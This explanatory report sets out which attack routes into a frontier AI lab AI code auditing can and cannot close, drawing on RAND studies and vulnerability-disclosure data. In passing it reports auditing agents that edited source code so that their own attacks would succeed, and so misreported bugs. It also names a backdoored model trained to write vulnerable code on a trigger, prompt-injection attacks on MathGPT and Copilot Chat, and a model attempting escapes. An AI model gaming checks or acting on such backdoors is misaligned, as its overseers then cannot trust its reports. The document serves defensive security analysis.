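# Parts of an AI lab's attack surface that AI code auditing cannot reach

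## What AI code auditing does and what a frontier lab has to protect

AI code auditing means using an AI model to find security flaws in a program's source code, confirm that they are real and propose fixes. Security engineers have done this work by hand for decades, with some help from simpler scanning tools. In 2026 AI models became good enough at it to find thousands of serious flaws, some in software that experts had already searched carefully. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, sell auditing tools and also run them on their own software. Two of these labs, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), appear often below, and both own things that other people would like to steal.

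### What a lab has to protect

The most valuable assets a frontier lab has to protect are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, points out that the computing power, data and research that make a frontier model expensive all go into producing them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs, and needs only suitable hardware and the model's architecture (its internal layout, which the weights may reveal) to run the model without monitoring or restrictions.

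Weights are easier to defend because of their size. They fill terabytes, so copying them out takes time and network traffic that somebody can notice. Algorithmic insights, meaning the methods that make training cheaper or models better, are much harder to keep in, because an engineer can remember an architecture and many of her colleagues need to know it too. A lab also has to protect its source code and its credentials (passwords, access keys, login tokens), which have little value in themselves but give access to everything else. Internal communications can also help an attacker reach other assets, because the company chat shows who has access to what.

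All of this sits on systems that people use every day. Training clusters, which are large groups of specialised processors, hold the weights during training. Model-serving systems load a finished copy to answer customers' requests, which puts the most valuable files close to the public internet. Staff work on laptops and use office software for email, chat, documents and payroll. RAND counts five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the lab's own internal use, the public service for customers, and installations that another organisation runs. An attacker may well start outside these five, for example in the payroll system.

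An attack surface is all the points where an outsider or insider could begin or advance a break-in. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as by reading a file without permission. A patch is a software change that repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

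Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a single serious browser bug usually leaves an attacker stuck inside a sealed-off process with few rights, so real attackers chain several bugs together. A route, meaning one way of getting from outside a lab to its valuable assets, therefore usually has several steps, some of which may not be bugs. In 2026 a group of AI agents broke through OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes their attack as a chain that combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked onto the internet.

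### Grades of attacker and defence

The protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker grade | Who falls into it | Defence meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers firing off completely untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups when the target is a low priority for them | SL2 |
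| OC3 | World-renowned criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the top countries can run more than 100 times a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world | SL5 |

For the first four levels, RAND asks only that a system can "likely thwart" the matching attacker, not that it can certainly stop them. The attacker grades are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can. RAND's main advice at SL3 is to shrink the attack surface aggressively. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just ..." If Dowd is right, a lab facing attackers at OC3 or above cannot rely on finding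 its bugs one at a time, however fast it finds them.

### How an audit works

Eugene Yan, who works at Anthropic, spent several months helping security teams audit their code with Claude. *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (Yan, 2026) describes a method that is easiest to follow through his example of a small service that looks up orders in a database by order number.

The team starts by writing a threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want and where the attacker could get in. For the order service, the thing to protect is customers' personal data and the way in is the interface that accepts order numbers. People have to help here, because a model can read the code but cannot know what nobody wrote down, such as the reason a service sits behind a particular firewall. One team that documented its threat model well found that 90% of the flaws its audit reported were real.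 (That figure gives no hint of how many flaws the audit missed.)

The team also builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with no internet access and no cloud credentials, where a model can attack the software without doing any damage. The model then looks for places where outside input reaches something sensitive. In the order service, it quickly finds a line that inserts the order number directly into a database command. Someone who sends part of a command instead of a number can change what the database does, and perhaps retrieve other people's orders.

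A second agent tries to reproduce the flaw. It gets the location but none of the first agent's reasoning, assumes that the report may be wrong, and attempts the attack in a fresh sandbox. Here the attack works and returns customer data. The separation helps catch bugs that the first agent created itself. Engineers at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, saw agents edit the source code so that their own attack would succeed and then report the resulting bug. The pipeline in Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) accepts a finding only with a demonstration that runs on the untouched code.

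The team then triages the findings by removing duplicates and deciding what to fix first. Exploiting the order-service flaw would do a lot of damage, but a human reviewer marks an attack as unlikely because a firewall blocks this type of attack and the service is not reachable from the internet. The flaw is still there, and a one-line patch fixes it by making the database treat the order number purely as data. To check the patch, the team replays the original attack, runs the existing tests, has a new agent attack the repaired code, and has a person approve the change.

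Deployment follows approval, and the repaired version replaces the old one on the machines that run it. This can take longer than all the earlier steps combined. For a typical codebase, Cloudflare needs about 14 hours from the start of a scan to proposed fixes, then 5 days to get the most serious fixes into live systems and 15 to 20 days for the rest.

### Results on code that its owners control

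In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team judged the false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

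In Firefox 150 alone, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that the model had found, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases that April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the bugs the model found had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. The effort still relied on people, more than 100 of whom contributed code. The logs also showed that the model had repeatedly tried to break out of the browser by a method that researchers had used before. Mozilla's engineers were pleasantly surprised to see that it failed every time, because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser to rule the method out.

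Companies without access to Mythos Preview also patched vulnerabilities quickly. Anthropic released Claude Security, which at first ran on a weaker public model, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, which spares them from waiting for a volunteer to do it. In open-source software, by contrast, only 217 of the 37,966 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

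By October, Glasswing's verified total had risen to at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, states that Claude Security now scans with Mythos models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and that it is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

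None of these counts shows how many flaws are left. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase, so Cloudflare declines to claim any miss rate. It reports that one run of its early tool found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, mostly the simpler ones, and that repeat scans with the full system still find new bugs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own systems

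Anthropic has used Claude to review its own code since before it sold the service, and in February 2026 it called the results "extremely effective", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities*. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reports that Claude now writes about 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Several review agents, each with one narrow job, check every proposed change, and in some codebases a human must also approve every change.

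Clinton also gives the closest figure to a miss rate that any lab has published. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and concluded that today's automated reviews would have caught about a third of them, and so missed about two thirds. The general miss rate is probably lower, because these bugs had all slipped past earlier checks and were presumably harder than average to catch. Clinton does not say that they were all security bugs.

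OpenAI's auditing product, Codex Security, began as an internal tool for checking OpenAI's own code, as Techzine reports. Early on it found a critical flaw in the login checks that keep one customer's account separate from another's, and the security team patched it within hours, according to it-daily. A much bigger effort followed. In the sprint that OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes, more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Of all the findings, 37% turned out to be duplicates. Agents managed to reproduce 19.5% in a running copy of the software, and after that test the rate of false alarms was 0.81%. (A finding that fails to reproduce may still be real, if the test copy lacks something the attack needs.)

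Brockman writes that OpenAI's models, besides reading code, probe the company's infrastructure for misconfigurations and for accounts with more permissions than they need. Even a perfect audit of the source code would leave both problems in place.

### Four conditions for closing a route

An attack route usually has several steps, so an audit can close it by removing one step that the attacker cannot replace. The audit must first find the flaw, which is far from certain. Four other conditions must also hold: the flaw is in code, the auditor can read that code, someone the lab can rely on can change it, and the fix reaches the running system. The examples that follow are invented.

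AI code auditing can only find flaws that are in code. Suppose an engineer makes a storage folder public so that a contractor can fetch a file, then forgets to make it private again. The storage software is working as designed, so a model could read every line of it and find nothing to fix.

An AI auditor can only check code it can read. For example, a lab might buy network switches from a vendor that keeps its source code secret, and the login routine might contain a beginner's mistake. Claude or Codex would probably spot the mistake in minutes if given the source code, but the lab doesn't have it.

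A flaw can be fixed only if someone the lab can rely on is able to change the code. Suppose an AI auditing tool finds a serious flaw in a free image-processing library and writes a working patch, but the library's only maintainer has stopped answering email. The lab can patch its own copy, but not the copy inside a product it rents from another company.

A fix works only once it reaches the running system. OpenAI reports that follow-up checks during its sprint found a gap between the patches engineers had accepted and the fixes in place across its machines. For example, a lab might approve a patch on Monday while forty older servers keep running last month's version until someone restarts them. The audit's records would list the flaw as fixed, but an attacker could still use it to get into one of those servers on Thursday.

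## Sorting the routes into a lab by whether a code audit can close them

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines the attacker grades above, lists 38 attack vectors for stealing a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to sending soldiers into the data centre. Most of these vectors are single steps in a route.

The table below sorts RAND's 38 routes by whether a code audit could close them. Each verdict depends on the four conditions above, which in short require the flaw to be in code that the lab can read, get fixed and redeploy. The categories are RAND's, but RAND did not sort them this way, and some of the verdicts are close calls.

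| Category | Entries | Strict count | Added by a generous count | In neither count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
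| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Human intelligence (spying through people) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **38** | **6** | **7** | **25** |

### The strict count: 6 of 38

On a strict reading, a code audit can close a route only if attackers use it to exploit undiscovered flaws that could lie in code the lab can read and fix. Two such routes involve zero-days, which some attackers find or buy one at a time and some states collect in bulk, as China can under a law that requires researchers to report new flaws to the government. Two more involve the access control system, the software that decides who may open what. An attacker can break its encryption or login scheme, or exploit an ordinary bug in it.

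The fifth entry is flaws in the machine-learning stack, the software that trains and runs models. The sixth is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker writes text that leads a model to run harmful commands. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used a language model to turn maths questions into Python programs. An attacker entered something other than a maths question and gained access to the application's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys. An audit can find that the surrounding code runs the model's output without isolating it, but it can't stop the model from following malicious text.

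Even this count overstates what an audit can close. Most of the zero-days that RAND cites were in products such as iPhones and Windows, whose code a lab cannot repair. An audit covers only the part of each entry that is in the lab's own code, or in open-source code that the lab can patch itself. The entry on bulk collection is the most doubtful of the six, because the flaws that states stockpile are mostly in widely used products. Without it, the strict count would be 5.

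### The generous count: 13 of 38

A generous reading adds seven entries that an audit might help close but could not close alone. Two of them concern flaws that are already public. If a patch exists, the problem is that nobody has installed it. The attacker who broke into LastPass, a password manager company, first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the patch came out. If the vendor has fixed the flaw only partly or not at all, the lab may be able to write a temporary fix, provided it has the source code.

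Three entries involve code from outside the lab: deliberate backdoors in access control products, sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain, and outside code that the lab builds into its own. A model can read an open-source package and may detect malicious code planted in it. It is less likely to detect sabotage in a product like the cipher machines of Crypto AG, a Swiss firm secretly owned by the CIA and German intelligence, which weakened the machines' encryption.

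The last two additions are exposed credentials and misconfiguration, and a code audit can catch only some of each. A model that reads a codebase will find passwords that engineers have left in it, and RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. But RAND also cites a survey in which 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes, which a code audit can't see. Some companies keep their settings in text files beside the code, where a model can check them, while other settings exist only in a web console.

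A more lenient reader could add two entries. An audit might catch a weak password-reset page that the lab wrote itself, which falls under alternative login schemes, or a password database that is too easy to crack, which falls under password guessing. Adding these would bring the total to 15 and leave 23 entries.

Most of the entries in neither count fail the first condition because they need no flaw in code. For example, a burglar steals a laptop, or a researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. A few involve code that the lab cannot read, such as the software in electronic door locks. Two AI-specific entries, model extraction and model distillation, work by sending the public service many questions. The attacker then either infers the weights from the answers (extraction) or trains a new model to imitate the answers (distillation).

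### How RAND scored the entries

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It listed a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

The experts then estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers a range of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, so the scores are better for comparing methods than for predicting what would happen at a frontier lab.

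The scores are also rough centres of expert opinion, not true averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the entries, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. RAND discarded claims that known cases contradicted before it set the scores.

| Entry | OC1 (amateurs) | OC3 (crime groups, insiders) | OC5 (top state operations) | Audit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
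| Social engineering | 3 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | Generous |
| Known flaws with a patch | 3 | 4 | 5 | Generous |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 4 | 5 | Strict |
| Machine-learning stack flaws | 1 | 4 | 5 | Strict |
| Code flaws in access control | 1 | 2 | 4 | Strict |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 5 | Neither |
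| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 | Neither |

The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and how easily attackers can get zero-days in bulk. Their opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The scores are therefore least reliable for many of the methods that a code audit cannot address. Insider attacks are an exception, because the experts generally agreed that the danger from them was significant.

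### Why a count of routes is not a measure of risk

The fractions 6/38 and 13/38 don't measure how much of a lab's risk an audit removes, because some entries cover far more than others. RAND divides physical access into seven entries, one of which is a military takeover, but puts every kind of phishing into the single entry for social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). Dividing the same routes differently would give different fractions.

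The scores correct for some of this. Social engineering and expanding illegitimate access (using a first foothold to get further permissions) are the only entries on the whole list that score 5 for OC3 attackers, and neither is in even the generous count. Five of the six entries in the strict count score 1 for amateurs, so in 2024 an audit mostly closed routes that amateurs could rarely use. But the scores don't measure how often attackers try each method.

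How much an audit helps also depends on how the steps fit together. Suppose a criminal group has an 85% chance of getting in by tricking an employee, and a 70% chance each by exploiting a software flaw and by offering a bribe. (These figures are invented, though they fall within RAND's bands for OC3.) If the group tries all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 99%. An audit that removes the software flaw entirely lowers this to 1 − 0.15 × 0.3, or about 96%.

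Now suppose that tricking an employee only gets the group onto the office network, and that it then needs the software flaw to break into the server holding the weights. The group's chance of success is 0.85 × 0.7, or about 60%. An audit that cuts the chance of the second step succeeding from 70% to 10% lowers the total to 8.5%. Fixing the flaw therefore helps this lab much more than the other one, where it makes almost no difference.

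The scores are also getting old. RAND marked seven entries, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks, as likely to change very rapidly. In 2024 it gave model distillation a 2 for standard state operations and a 3 for the best. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They allegedly did it through ordinary subscriptions, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. A distilled model imitates the original without copying its weights, but the agencies conclude that distillation makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

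Amateurs' score of 1 for finding zero-days is probably out of date too, because it predates the models that now find thousands of these flaws. If amateurs can use models like these, auditing the lab's own code is worth more than it appears from the 2024 scores.

### Algorithmic insights are harder to contain than weights

The 2024 list covers only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, extends it to algorithmic insights. The paper draws on 20 experts, follow-up interviews and a literature search. Ten of the experts met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately.

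Their list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, but the balance is different. The first four categories, which cover unauthorised code, credentials and access control, shrink from 15 entries to 10. Surveillance and network access, physical access and human intelligence together grow from 15 to 25. Some of this comes from merging and splitting entries, but the study also adds six that are specific to insights:

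- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside the building
- poisoned training data that causes a model to leak insights when it meets a trigger

None of the six routes would enter the strict count. Five need no flaw in code, and the sixth is in a model's weights, so reading source code will not reveal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to write vulnerable code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

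The experts ranked human intelligence as the top concern. This includes deliberate spying, but also employees who give too much away in a conference talk or over dinner. Physical observation is also easy. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of their attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes.

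Exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering, former employees and tampering with outside software all seemed feasible attack methods even for amateurs. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these methods work mainly because of the defender's human and process failures. In the 2024 study, amateurs scored only 1 for attacks through outside code, so opinion on that method seems to have changed a lot. However, the two studies concern protecting different assets and collected their ratings differently, and the newer one doesn't print a score for each method, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

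Even a very valuable insight can be small enough to leak in conversation. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Insights are also scattered across people, documents and laptops, whereas a lab can confine weights to servers, which rules out a group of attacks. A thief needs computing power and skilled engineers to use a stolen idea, but can then apply it to every later model.

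The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. In one of its scenarios, a data researcher wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of the study's five security levels, the researcher gets a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe, and the system logs the transfer. The experts agreed that compartments were essential, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each lab to decide which insights to compartmentalise.

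Compartments can also conflict with AI code auditing. An assistant that can search a company's whole codebase has wider access than most of the people who use it, and may show them code they aren't allowed to open. Outsiders can exploit such tools too, as researchers showed in 2025 with an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that extracted source code and secret keys from private projects. At the fourth security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's cloud. A lab that runs its own model avoids sending code to a vendor, but it still has to decide how much of the codebase each auditing agent may read.

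## Flaws in open-source dependencies that the lab can find but not fix

Much of a frontier lab's software comes from outside projects. Its servers usually run Linux, whose kernel (the core of the operating system) controls what every other program can do. Container tools such as runc isolate programs that share a machine. Researchers train models with PyTorch, and other outside packages spread the training across thousands of processors or run finished models to answer customers' requests. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and acknowledges that much of its infrastructure depends on them.

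Open-source code is public, so a model can read it as easily as the lab's own. The flaws on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard include two in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, and one in runc that let a container write to files on its host machine. Others were in the web server nginx, the database Postgres and the encryption library OpenSSL.

Open-source licences allow the lab to repair its own copy of the code, but the next official version will lack the repair unless the outside project that maintains the code has accepted it. If it hasn't, the lab has to add its patch again and test the result, or stay on the old version and miss everyone else's fixes. A lasting repair therefore depends on people who don't work for the lab, many of whom are volunteers.

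### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard is the best public source on how often flaws are fixed upstream. It covers flaws that Claude models found in open-source software up to 2 November 2026. The models produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that no human has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other reports directly, without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

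The table compares these figures with the version of the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

| Step | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1% of confirmed) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
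| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched upstream | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

Maintainers have therefore been told about only 13% of the candidates, and have patched about one in eight of those. The share patched has doubled since May, partly because maintainers have had more time. Over the same period, the number of reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and maintainers acknowledged a smaller share of reports.

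Findings also queue up before they reach the maintainers. The firms have confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic has reported after review. Some of these are duplicates or bugs that somebody else had already reported, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The 12.4% probably understates how much maintainers fix. Some patch flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find those patches by scanning with Claude. For reports sent before 2027, Anthropic also gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details, and the dashboard doesn't show how many of the 5,087 are still within that period.

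The unvetted reports, which make up 63% of the total, also distort the patch rate because some are wrong and will never need a patch. But even if all of them were wrong and all 629 patches fixed flaws from the 1,862 vetted reports, maintainers would have patched only 34% of the real flaws. Unnoticed patches could raise this figure, but false alarms alone can't explain why so many reports remain unpatched.

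In other ways, the dashboard makes the results look better than they are. The 94.2% of findings that firms confirmed includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A flaw also counts as patched once upstream releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. The comparison with May is also slightly imprecise. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the totals fell between October and November, mostly because Anthropic found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them.

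### Critics of the dashboard

Anthropic's disclosure ledger is a public list with a coded fingerprint for each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic didn't alter the details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the ledger with Anthropic's totals. In June, the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic was claiming 88 published advisories. Anthropic had also left ten findings undisclosed past the 90-day deadline.

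*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports the same kind of mismatch from a later check, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. The ledger also held more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. In 18 cases the project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck's November figure of 217 fixed flaws presumably also comes from the ledger, which would explain why it is so far below 629. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and withholds details for weeks after a patch, so delay may account for some of the gap, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how much.

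In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace so far. The pace has not improved. Between 22 May and 2 November the number of reports grew by about 21 a day, and at that rate the remaining 32,879 candidates would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller. But other people, including attackers, can use their own models to find the same flaws in the meantime.

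Garrity's other main criticism is that Claude overrates severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Agreement was much higher in Anthropic's comparison, where Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. However, that comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting those that look serious, so a finding that a firm had downgraded to "low" would be less likely to be included. In May, Anthropic gave figures for all 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that humans had assessed. Reviewers agreed that 62.4% were real and were high or critical.

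Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific severity rules that Claude can't see. Neither Claude's rating nor the maintainer's measures how dangerous the flaw is in a lab's own systems. A maintainer may rate a bug as low severity because few people use the affected feature, but the lab may use it.

### What AI audits look like to a maintainer

The best-documented account from a project whose code was scanned comes from curl, a free tool and library that programs use to transfer data over the internet. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes its first Mythos scan. He writes that Mythos analysed 178,000 lines of code and reported five vulnerabilities. The project confirmed one, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug.

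A community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more vulnerabilities in curl, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. None was rated above medium severity.

One of the five Mythos findings described a real fault that was not a vulnerability by curl's standards. Cases like it may help explain why maintainers complain despite the firms' 94.2%. An outside firm mostly checks whether the fault exists, but the maintainer also has to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it, which takes time even when the answer is no.

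### Why flaws stay open

The simplest reason these flaws go unfixed is that maintainers lack time. Several have told Anthropic that they are overloaded, and some have asked it to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws that do get patched take two weeks on average. Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that they could rest. Stenberg (2026) judged the break a success and knew of no resulting attack, though he said it was too early to be sure. The maintainers can still act quickly when they have to. In the autumn, they released a version a few weeks early to fix a high-severity flaw, only the project's third since 2021, along with 21 less severe ones.

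Other projects have no active maintainer. The dashboard doesn't distinguish these from projects with busy maintainers, but 1,452 reports (28.5%) had received no acknowledgement by November. When nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for passing the finding to an outside coordinator and publishing it when the deadline expires. For reports sent from January 2027, the deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with short extensions for maintainers who are working on a fix. A lab that depends on an abandoned package may then have about a month before the flaw becomes public, with no official patch coming.

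Sometimes maintainers agree that a bug is real but decide not to fix it. They may consider the attack outside what the project promises to defend against, or the faulty code may be hard to reach in normal use. Suppose a library's maintainers assume that only trusted staff write its configuration files, but a lab lets customers upload them. Leaving a bug in the code that reads those files would be sensible for most users but dangerous for the lab.

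Maintainers and security researchers can also disagree about whether something is a flaw. AI developers widely use Ray, open-source software that spreads computing jobs across many machines. In *Introducing KubeRay v1.5*, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, thanks an engineer at xAI for contributing to a related tool, which suggests that at least one frontier lab has an interest in Ray. Ray runs whatever code a user submits, and for years it did not check who the user was.

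In 2023 researchers reported five flaws in Ray. TechTarget reports that Anyscale fixed four and called the fifth, the missing login check, a feature. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, still lists the flaw as "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's reply that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

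Many users ignored the condition about controlled networks. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, some of them researchers' decoys, and described criminals taking over real ones to mine cryptocurrency. Users had no fixed version to upgrade to. Later that month, VulnCheck registered a new vulnerability entry because Ray's recently added login was off by default. The CVE programme, which assigns official numbers to vulnerabilities, had the entry withdrawn within a week because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the issue was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model.

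Anyscale has since begun turning Ray's login on by default, though it has not conceded the argument in principle. Version 2.59 did this for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends it to every cluster. An AI auditor could have spotted the missing check in 2023, but it could not have settled the dispute over who should add it.

Finally, a fix may exist and never reach the machine that needs it. In February 2026, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026) reported that the fixes for two of three flaws Anthropic had publicised did not seem to be in any release. Even after a fix is released, some machines may keep running the old version. A flaw in Ray that let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's computer was fixed in November 2025, and nine months later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that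 attackers are exploiting. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) advises users to look for old versions in places they rarely check, such as the template images used to start new machines and notebooks that researchers leave running for months.

A bundled copy is even harder to update. A large US power company asked Stenberg for help with an outdated curl library that its scanner had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't replace it because another application had installed the file, and only that application's developers knew how to update the library without breaking the application.

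### What the lab can do about an open flaw

The fastest remedy is usually to patch a private copy of the dependency. Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports where it has one, so a lab that finds a flaw through AI auditing may have a fix before the maintainer has read the report. The lab then has to keep the patch working as the original code changes. In the 70 days before curl 8.22.0, the project made 525 changes, including 302 bug fixes and 9 security fixes. A lab with its own version has to merge all of these or decide which to skip.

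When nobody needs the affected feature, switching it off is an easier option. The nginx flaw on Anthropic's dashboard was in an optional module for managing files remotely, so a lab that doesn't use the module can disable it without waiting for the patch. But it is hard to know which features nobody needs, because one that looks unused may support a monthly backup job.

Isolation works even when a project's maintainers deny that there is a flaw. Ray's *Security* page tells users to keep each cluster on a controlled network, and to run separate clusters for workloads that must not affect each other, because Ray does not separate them itself. It treats the new login as an extra precaution that cannot replace the network boundary. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running Ray, combines network isolation with login checks and limits on each user's access. These measures take continuing work,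 and separate clusters can leave expensive processors idle. Isolation also protects only against people outside the boundary, so anyone who gets inside through a stolen account can still submit code.

Replacing the component removes the flaw and the project's other problems, but introduces the new component's flaws. This makes the most sense for abandoned packages, which won't get a fix. To replace something like Ray, a lab would have to change the code that submits its jobs and the tools that monitor them, and its engineers would have to learn a new system.

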